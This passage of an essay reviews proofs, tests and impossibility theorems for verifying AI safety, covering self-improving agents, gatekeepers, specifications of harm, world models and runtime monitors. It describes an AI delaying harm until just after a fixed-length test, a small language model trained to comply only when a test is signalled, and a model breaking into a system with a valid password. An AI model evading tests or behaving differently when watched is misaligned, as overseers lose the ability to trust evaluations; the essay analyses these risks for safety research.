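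*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of such proofs. An agent must assume probabilities to prove anything about its surroundings, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. This is a fair objection to proofs about what will happen in the world. It is weaker against the theorem Yudkowsky wanted, which concerns what the AI will try to do given its beliefs, whether or not they are true.

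### Waiting for a proof that never comes

An AI that acts only on what it can prove may act too late or never. If a dam will overflow in six hours and its controller needs ten hours to prove that opening a gate is safe, the controller will keep the gate closed and the town will flood. An AI whose highest priority was to remain provably friendly might be worse, since it could turn everything around it into machinery for finding proofs and never help anyone.

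The objection is strongest against systems that need a proof for every action. The Gödel machine needs a proof only to change its code, and its original program keeps working while it searches for one. Because its utility function counts computing time, it might even prove that it should spend less time on proofs. The machine could still be stuck with a mediocre program for as long as it runs, and a company that used it would probably lose to one that accepted tests instead of proofs.

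### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead of proofs because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its own test results, suggests an improvement and edits its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its test score.

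After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to choose the best of several attempts. The improvements also carried over to a language model the system hadn't used during the run.

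The archive accepts changes that make an agent worse. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in score, and a rule that required proof of immediate improvement would have rejected both. The original Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that it would lead to a net gain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

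None of this proves anything about goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests omit something important, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse over many generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and saw no sign of harmful behaviour. The underlying language model never changed, so the experiment involved much less change than one in which an AI trains its own replacement.

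Moser and colleagues prove that repeated testing can go wrong even without an adversary. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for a test with a time limit. It scores 0 on the test, although its true score is 10. Each update then makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, its test score has risen to 5 and its true score has fallen to 5. The test correctly measured an improvement each time, yet the program now solves half as many tasks. Testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this occasionally.

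Tests can still provide a guarantee of a weaker kind. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score. If the designers will tolerate a total risk of 5 per cent, one version of the method allows the k-th attempt a risk of

0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many attempts follow, which avoids the build-up of risk that worried Yudkowsky.

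The stricter tests need more evidence, but the increase is modest. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 9,500 test cases are enough on the first attempt to give a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by five percentage points, and about 40,000 are enough on the millionth. In one of their simulations, a system that instead accepted changes after a quick screening made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs.

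But the guarantee covers only the score that the designers chose. In Moser's example, the timed score really rises at every step, so this method could accept all five updates. The AI also must not be able to rewrite the test, the record of how much risk it has used, or the code that enforces the rule. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to these parts.

Other developers are letting their systems change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that after such an edit, any guarantee about the old procedure needs checking again. It is still an open question whether safeguards for systems built on language models survive a long series of these changes. Zhang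 and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system that the AI can't modify and that can halt the rest.

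## Do impossibility theorems rule out verifying an AI?

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning. Broader theorems limit what any method can determine about programs in general. Critics of verification conclude from these broader theorems that nobody will ever verify a powerful AI, but whether this follows depends on which programs need to be verified.

### A program that waits, then does harm

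The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program does stop, waiting long enough will show it. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer for every program.

Suppose such a method existed as a program, D. A contrary program could then give D its own code and do the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "stops", the contrary program loops forever, and if D answers "runs forever", it stops. D is wrong either way, so D can't exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare D to a library catalogue that lists which books will have a sequel. The contrary program is like an author who looks up her own book and then does the reverse.

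The same problem arises when somebody asks whether a program is harmful. Take any computation at all and write this program around it:

1. Run the computation, with no effect on the outside world.
2. If it ever stops, do harm.

A program that runs a harmless computation and then does harm if it finishes is safe exactly when the computation never stops. A method that could tell, for every program, whether it will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They showed that no general procedure could guarantee containment, even if people had already written perfect control strategies in a programming language.

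Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, the behaviour might be "answers every question politely", where a program that runs forever without answering doesn't count. If the second step is changed to "if the computation ever stops, answer every question politely", the new program has the behaviour exactly when the computation stops. The theorem covers only what programs do, so it is still easy to check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

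Roman Yampolskiy, who considers powerful AI impossible to contain, acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

The most careful recent work on this question is by Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it likes, but it needs a certificate for every verdict. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

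| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A recording of the program opening the safe proves that it violated the first rule. Compliance is harder to prove, because some safe programs have no certificate. If every safe program had one, anyone could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They could run a computation while searching for a certificate that the program "run this computation, then open the safe" is safe. That program is safe exactly when the computation never stops, so either the computation would stop or the search would find a certificate.

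For the second rule, two reports that have matched so far may differ on the next page. If one report has a page the other lacks, the other program may just be slow. For the third rule, a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later, and no finite record covers infinitely many customers.

Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only when a finite record is enough to settle it. "Send the auditor a signed statement before changing any file" is such a rule, because once the program has complied, nothing it does later can change that. Certificates cannot confirm compliance with rules of the form "never do X" or "always eventually do X", and much of what people want from a friendly AI takes the "never" form.

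Adding rules to a gatekeeper does not avoid this problem. For any gatekeeper that never makes a false claim, there is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Such a certificate would be false, because the program would find it and open the safe, so none can exist. The program searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe but has no certificate. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple gatekeepers, and each time it was less than 1,000 characters longer than the gatekeeper's code.

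That program is harmless, though. A gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't certify will reject some safe ones but never admit a harmful one. The theorem therefore limits how useful a reliable gatekeeper can be, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

Pérez-Acle's last theorem makes this precise. A gatekeeper that must admit certain programs can do so without ever admitting a forbidden one if there is a checkable list that includes all the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. It doesn't matter which other safe programs are on the list. Linux already uses a gatekeeper like this for small programs that extend its kernel, admitting the ones it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

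### Time limits and random programs

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about their behavior has a computable answer. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. But at a billion steps a second, the check would take about 40 trillion years.

A time limit helps more. If the rule is "don't open the safe in the first million steps", the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can feed its own code to the gatekeeper, then open the safe if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing if it is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within the million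 steps, the verdict is wrong. A much faster gatekeeper must therefore sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

He tested eight gatekeepers against contrary programs written specifically for them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that used the whole limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

Ordinary programs are much easier. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. These are the results for unsafe programs of 24 instructions, the longest he tried:

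| Length of the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Across all lengths, only two unsafe programs passed a 64-step test, and none passed a test of 128 steps or more. The test for the secrecy rule, however, wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs no matter how long it ran, because those programs published the same endless report at different speeds for the two memos.

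Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That is reassuring about accidents, although random programs of 24 instructions are a poor guide to the programs an AI would write. It is less reassuring if an AI is trying to get a harmful program past a test, because an AI that knows the test lasts 128 steps can delay the harm until step 129.

### Systems that change themselves

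*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that verification is impossible both for a fixed AI and for one that modifies itself. It applies Rice's theorem to a fixed AI with unlimited possible inputs, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to finite machines. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no general method can establish every safety property that holds on all finite computers. But the paper also states that an exhaustive search can settle whether a property holds on any one finite computer. A developer also needs only a proof of one property for one design, not a method that works for every property.

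His main theorem about self-modification concerns a fixed procedure that turns each program into its successor. No method can determine, for every program, whether the procedure changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. The theorem assumes that the procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe, so it doesn't apply to a procedure proven to keep every safe program safe.

He then draws a stronger conclusion, that even when a program is known to be safe, no method can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the procedure deletes its answers to every input except 0. If we know the current program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be. The only hard question is whether the current program is safe, which Rice's theorem already shows is undecidable in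 general.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing its behaviour. But he accepts that his theorem may not apply to an AI that can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. For example, an AI might be free to replace its search method but not the code that keeps the safe shut.

He also rejects having one AI supervise another, because the supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and so just as hard to verify. This overlooks the fact that a small proof checker can check a proof about a program far more complicated than itself. He also argues that a verifier can examine only a limited sample of behaviour, since nobody can inspect infinitely many cases. But the proof about the heater covered infinitely many starting temperatures in a few lines, because it followed from the controller's rule rather than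 from a sample of the controller's behaviour.

### Hard to check, but how hard?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that AI alignment rests on a "fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five mathematical arguments. The soundest is about the time needed to check a system. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, we can build an AI that reads m bits and acts safely if and only if those bits make the formula true. The AI is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true.

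Deciding whether a Boolean formula is always true is coNP-complete. A "no" has a short certificate, which is a set of values that makes the formula false, but nobody knows how to give every "yes" a short certificate. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, so most researchers doubt that one exists. Checking that an AI is safe on every input is at least as hard as this problem in the worst case.

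Yao says the difficulty remains when people tolerate a tiny share of errors, such as one in a billion. However, the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. One in a billion is below that limit only for systems with 29 input bits or fewer, and a computer can check those by trying every input, at most 537 million. The result for perfect safety still matters if an adversary is looking for the one bad input.

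Another of Yao's theorems is that safe neural networks are so rare that a random choice has zero probability of finding one, but this conflicts with the proof's assumption that a network's safety margin changes smoothly as its parameters change. Under that assumption, a network with some margin to spare stays safe after any small enough change, so the safe networks can't have zero probability. Similarly, the heater stays within its limit if its switch-off temperature is raised from 28 degrees to anything up to 28.5. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Yao also claims that training an AI to be more capable generally makes it less safe, and supports this with a two-sentence proof sketch.

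If a problem is coNP-complete, a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for many others, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The label doesn't specify how long a check takes. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made the stronger claim that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Results that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification takes exponential time no longer support that conclusion.

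Yao's reduction doesn't use the hypothesis, so it still stands. So do other proofs that a problem is NP-hard, coNP-hard or PSPACE-hard (PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes). Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking some specifications on a single finite computer is PSPACE-hard. He then says that no method can be faster than exponential unless all PSPACE problems are easy, but this never followed. A method could be faster than exponential and still be impractical. For a problem of size 1,000, it might take around 10^30 steps, while an exponential method might take 10^301.

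### Safe outputs that are too complicated

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that a fixed theory cannot prove any statement of the form "this record complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. Suppose a theory could prove such a statement for n equal to one million. A program could go through the theory's proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the record. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the record's complexity is at most 10,000, which contradicts the proved statement.

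Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. The theorem doesn't show this, because what can't be proved is that a record exceeds that complexity. Gregory Chaitin established that limit in 1974, without mentioning policies. Suppose a car's policy is to stay below 30 miles an hour, and it records a million speeds that vary as randomly as coin flips. A verifier can certify compliance by checking that each speed is below 30. It doesn't need to prove that the record is complex, which it might be unable to do.

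As a remedy, Hasan proposes that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the conclusion. If some compliant outputs had no proof in the verifier's theory, the AI could not attach one to them.

### Two robots that pass the same tests

The papers so far assume that the verifier can read the program. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what a verifier can learn from behaviour alone. In its example, two robots have to cross lava by a bridge, which has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. The first robot always avoids the lava. The second avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails but otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. The two behave identically in every test, but outside the tests half the bridges have no guardrails, and there the second robot would take the shortcut.

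Santos-Grueiro proves that if two systems behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The conclusion is almost the same as the assumption, and he says he doesn't intend it as a universal impossibility result. But he also shows that such systems are easy to make. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled a test, and it behaved differently when the signal was only implicit.

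He also derives a useful limit on how far a system's behaviour can change outside the tests. Let I be the amount of information, in bits, that the system gets about whether it is in a test. If it can't tell at all, I is 0, and if it always knows, I is 1. Assuming tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any particular kind of action can differ between them by at most

√(2 × I)

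If I is 0.0002, the difference is at most 2 percentage points. More realistic tests therefore provide better evidence, but the limit is still loose, because a disaster that never happens in tests could happen in 2 per cent of real cases. Testers would also have to know how much information the system gets, which is difficult when the system is better than people at noticing clues.

None of this applies to a proof based on the program itself. A verifier with access to the second robot's rules would find the one about guardrails, if somebody had written the rules in a readable form.

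### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

The main reply to the results about arbitrary programs is that a builder doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. For example, one program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove for centuries. A second program does nothing. If the conjecture is true, the two programs have the same effect, but anybody can verify the second, so a builder who wants a safe program has no reason to pick the first.

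Melo and colleagues develop this reply. They suggest starting with a few components proved safe and combining them in ways proved to preserve safety. Builders could then make an unlimited number of safe systems without having to decide whether an arbitrary system is safe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, accepts part of this point. He cites Yao's result among others, but grants that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

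Melo and colleagues also propose a filter in which a "judge" program checks each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default answer. The filter works only if the AI finishes its calculation, so they want AIs that always halt. Chatbots already do, because their developers limit the length of each answer. But an agent that calls a chatbot repeatedly may never halt unless the agent has a limit too. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the AI to stop or a utility function that penalises taking longer. The counter seems safer, since a penalty only works if the AI tries to avoid it.

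Their title overstates what halting can do. They admit that halting makes it possible to check alignment but doesn't guarantee alignment. Even checking requires a finite number of possible inputs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that reads a number n, runs some computation for n steps, and outputs 1 if the computation has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. The program always halts, but it outputs 0 for every n only if the computation never stops, so checking that it does would require solving the halting problem. Limiting inputs to 1,000 bits makes the number of cases finite, but there are still about 10^301 of them.

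A filter removes almost all of the difficulty for simple prohibitions. Builders can take any program, however obscure, and add a check that blocks the instruction to open the safe. If nothing can bypass the check, the new program provably never opens the safe. If the original program would never have opened it, the check blocks nothing and the new program does everything the original did. Builders then have a proof without giving up any useful behaviour, even though nobody can determine whether the original program would have opened the safe.

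The reply has limits when the AI writes or downloads programs and runs them, as leading models now do. Each new program is close to arbitrary, so it needs its own proof or has to run behind a filter, and the system will sometimes have to refuse harmless programs. Builders also don't choose the contents of a trained neural network the way they choose components, so they may not have a proof that the network has any interesting property.

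An impossibility theorem would rule out verified AI only if it proved that every program above some level of ability lacks a proof of safety. None of these papers proves that, and Melo and colleagues don't show that a very capable program with such a proof exists. Their filter also depends on a judge that can recognise a bad output. That is easy when the bad output is a single instruction, such as opening a safe, but no single instruction corresponds to harming people.

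## Can good behaviour and the world be described well enough for a proof?

Anyone who wants to prove that an AI won't harm people first has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on what happens after somebody follows it. Advice to stop taking a medicine might save one patient and kill another, so a formal definition would need a detailed model of the patient. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Some cases would stay controversial even if everybody agreed on the facts. For example, a chatbot that helps a smoker find cheaper cigarettes saves him money but may shorten his life.

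A definition of harm also has to specify what counts as caused by the AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The specification then limits the probability that someone is hurt who otherwise would not have been.

Suppose an AI takes over dispatching ambulances to 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom would have died without it. The AI saves 30 of those 50, but 5 other patients die because their ambulance went to somebody else. Deaths fall from 50 to 25, yet the AI has harmed 5 patients in 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the limit on harm is 0.1 per cent, the AI can't take over the dispatching. An AI that could have saved the 30 at no risk to anybody, but didn't, would pass with a harm score of zero. Harm here is measured against what happens if the AI does nothing.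 Once the AI has run the ambulances for ten years and the human dispatchers have left, doing nothing means that no ambulance comes, so almost anything else looks harmless.

Developers often use a measurable proxy, such as hospital admissions, but a powerful optimiser might reduce admissions by making hospitals harder to get into. Developers could also train a network to infer from people's choices what those people consider harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several utility functions, and that people usually can't interpret the learned result. A proof that relied on such a network would show only that the AI avoids whatever the network labels as harm.

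A rule that is stricter than necessary can be easier to state. For example, developers might require that the AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its own computer, but this would also rule out useful actions such as sending ambulances.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that programmers give an AI a procedure for working out human values instead of writing those values down themselves. In its simplest example, a person must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He picks box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms his decision is A and his volition is B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extend this idea to everybody by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would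 then act where those wishes agreed.

To use this as a specification in a theorem, somebody would have to write down at least four things:

1. A method for finding out what each person wants now.
2. A rule for extrapolating that person, including which facts they learn and how far they may change.
3. A measure of agreement between people, and a rule for cases where they disagree.
4. A link from the agreed wishes to physical outcomes that the AI can bring about.

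None of these has an accepted mathematical form. The second is hard to define because the order of learning may matter. A juror who hears the prosecution first may reach a different verdict from one who hears the defence first, so the rule would have to choose an order or show that every order gives the same result. The third has the same problem as the company board that couldn't choose a city, because each person's extrapolated wishes might be consistent and still form a circle when combined with everyone else's. Acting only where people strongly agree avoids some of these cases, but somebody has to choose how strong the agreement must be, and with a threshold of 95 per cent the AI could overrule 400 million of eight billion people.

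The procedure also needs a model of how people would think after changes that nobody has undergone, so there would be no data to test the model against. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. The specification would then contain an AI about as hard to verify as the one it was meant to govern.

Ammann proposes a more modest version of the idea in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis. She wants specifications that come close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection", and would get them by having real people deliberate about questions such as acceptable risk. This is much more practical than simulating humanity, and it suits questions narrow enough for a group to discuss in the time available.

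### Rules about hertz and passwords

Some specifications are easy to write. The current in Britain's electricity grid alternates about 50 times a second, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. A rule that it must stay within 1 per cent of 50 hertz takes one line:

for every time t in the next hour, 49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5

An instrument can measure the grid's frequency, f, and everybody can agree on whether the grid broke the rule. But the rule is incomplete, because a controller could obey it by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. Engineers would add limits on how many homes lose power and how hot the cables get. People already know how to measure these quantities, unlike the things missing from a definition of friendliness.

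Dalrymple proposed balancing an electricity grid as one of the first uses. He looked for applications that experts already understood in principle, that people could measure in enough detail, and whose outcomes didn't depend too heavily on small differences in starting conditions. He also wanted an existing controller for comparison. A chatbot's effect on a country's politics would meet none of these four criteria.

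It can also help to write the rule for the whole system rather than for one part of it. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but it is fairly easy to state that a car must not hit one. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera misses people.

Computer security has some of the clearest rules. *Provably safe systems* gives the example that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. But a system can satisfy a rule like this and still be insecure. The same paper mentions that for 15 years the code that guarded against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that no missile could launch without the correct code would have been valid but nearly worthless. Claude Mythos 5 also broke in with a valid password, which the rule about credentials would have allowed.

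### "The only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and begin with easier ones like these. They would have people write the specifications, with help from AI. They also imagine a top layer of rules that might encode basic human values, but don't explain how to write it.

Their subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his incompleteness theorems. It states that if a claim is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, the claim has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason from there:

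1. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states.
2. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. People therefore need technology whose safety has a proof.

The second step is right for a single, completely described finite computer, because a proof could check every state, however long that took. It doesn't carry over to the physical world, where a missing proof may mean only that the axioms leave something unspecified. If the heater's axioms put no limit on the thermometer's error, nobody can prove that the room stays below 30 degrees, even if the real thermometer works perfectly.

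An AI that can't break a proven theorem can still look for circumstances in which the theorem's axioms are false and its guarantee no longer applies. To guard against this, Tegmark and Omohundro want provably reliable sensors and hardware that erases its secret keys when somebody tampers with it. But the proofs for those devices also depend on axioms.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than it supports requiring proofs.

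### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI with 15 others, and it is broader and more cautious. It covers any AI that comes with a quantitative guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should set a level of risk, ideally one that society has chosen, and the verifier shows how reliably the AI meets the specification in the model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overstate the dangers.

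Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against scientists' models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
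| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Simplified models, with a proof that they respect the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
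| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

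The top level for world models has no world model. It suits claims about pure calculation, such as the claim that a program sorts lists correctly, which don't depend on the state of the world. Claims about injuries or power cuts do depend on it, so they can't be proved at this level. Extrapolated volition would belong at level 7 for specifications, where the framework offers no method.

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The heater has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier, since anybody can read the proof. A high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 10 proof that an AI meets the specification "be helpful" wouldn't reassure many people if a black-box program determined what counts as helpful.

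One system can, for example, combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it. The framework also separates two kinds of uncertainty. If engineers know that a valve sticks once in 10,000 uses, they can put that probability in the model. If they don't know how often it sticks, they can list both possibilities without probabilities and require the proof to hold in both cases.

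### Thirty-six trillion cells

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic description of the world good enough for the dangers that matter most. Dickson's first example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but the check didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, programming accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the number of failures in 100 missions from about 50 to about 40.

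Biology is even harder to describe precisely. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to people is to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require data on their starting condition. Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and each person's brain is different.

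Nobody knows in advance whose minds a proof about misinformation would have to model, because a chatbot's reply might go into a private email or a political speech. Misinformation is also difficult to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

A commenter on the essay called parts of it a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested, among other things, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and the commenter's point was that checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a good answer for a synthesiser that uses a list. But the 2024 paper also describes a system that rejects any sequence somebody could use to make a substance harmful to health, and Dickson's objection applies to that system. A list also can't protect people from pathogens nobody has thought to include, and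 the bioterrorists in *Provably safe systems* use AI to design their virus.

Another critic, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), makes a milder complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

### Pedestrians who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered several of these objections. They accept that no model of people is likely to be both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead a conservative model, which lists everything a person might do without having to predict which of those things the person will do. The proof must then hold in each case.

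A proof can allow for everything people might do, but this can make the system too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car's path runs one metre from the kerb, and the model assumes that any pedestrian may step out at up to two metres a second. Somebody could be in front of the car in half a second. With good brakes, which slow the car by about eight metres a second every second, it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 14 kilometres an hour or less. A rule that it must always be able to stop before anybody reaches its path would therefore force it to drive that slowly past every bus queue. Human drivers go faster because they assume that most people won't jump out. If the engineers add that assumption, the car becomes useful but the guarantee gets weaker. The same problem applies to an AI that talks to people, because the things they might do with its answers include starting a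 war.

Another reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, somebody must be able to build an accurate enough model of the world. This is partly right, because a successful plan depends on good predictions. But the AI needs to predict only whether its plan will succeed, not the plan's other effects, just as a burglar has to understand the lock but not what the theft will do to the family. The AI's predictions might also be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret.

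Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

They also answer Goertzel's worry, repeated in *On Controllability of AI*, that new physics could make an old proof irrelevant. The specification can require the AI to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. But they concede that perfect physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

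### Stopping when the model is wrong

The most practical reply is to keep checking the model while the AI runs. A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings, and if they disagree, a simpler backup system takes over. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because switching everything off may be dangerous, for example if the AI is driving a car. Developers can also certify an AI for a limited period and require a new certificate before it continues, so the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

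The heater shows how well this can work. Its thermometer breaks and always reads 20 degrees. According to the model, a minute of heating should raise the reading to 21.5. When the reading stays at 20, the monitor switches the heater off, leaving the room at a comfortable 21.5 degrees.

If the thermometer instead reads three degrees too low, the readings match the model exactly, so the monitor detects no fault while the real temperature cycles between 30.5 and 32. In a heatwave the monitor detects the problem, because the reading rises with the heater off. But the backup can't help, since it can only switch off the heater, which is already off.

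Monitoring helps most when it reveals errors in the model early and people can still undo the damage. It would help much less against an engineered virus, because an outbreak might be the first observation that contradicts the model.

### One in a billion or one in a hundred

A certificate might state that the risk of disaster is one in a billion. That number comes from inside the world model. To get the risk in the real world, somebody also has to consider the case where the model is wrong. Let c be the certified risk, w the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and h the probability of disaster if it is. Then

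total risk = (1 − w) × c + w × h

The certificate gives no information about h, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If w is 1 per cent, the total risk may be as high as

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000000099

or about 1 per cent, which is ten million times the certified figure. A stronger proof hardly changes this:

| Certified risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Highest possible total risk |
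|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 1.0000000001% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1000001% |
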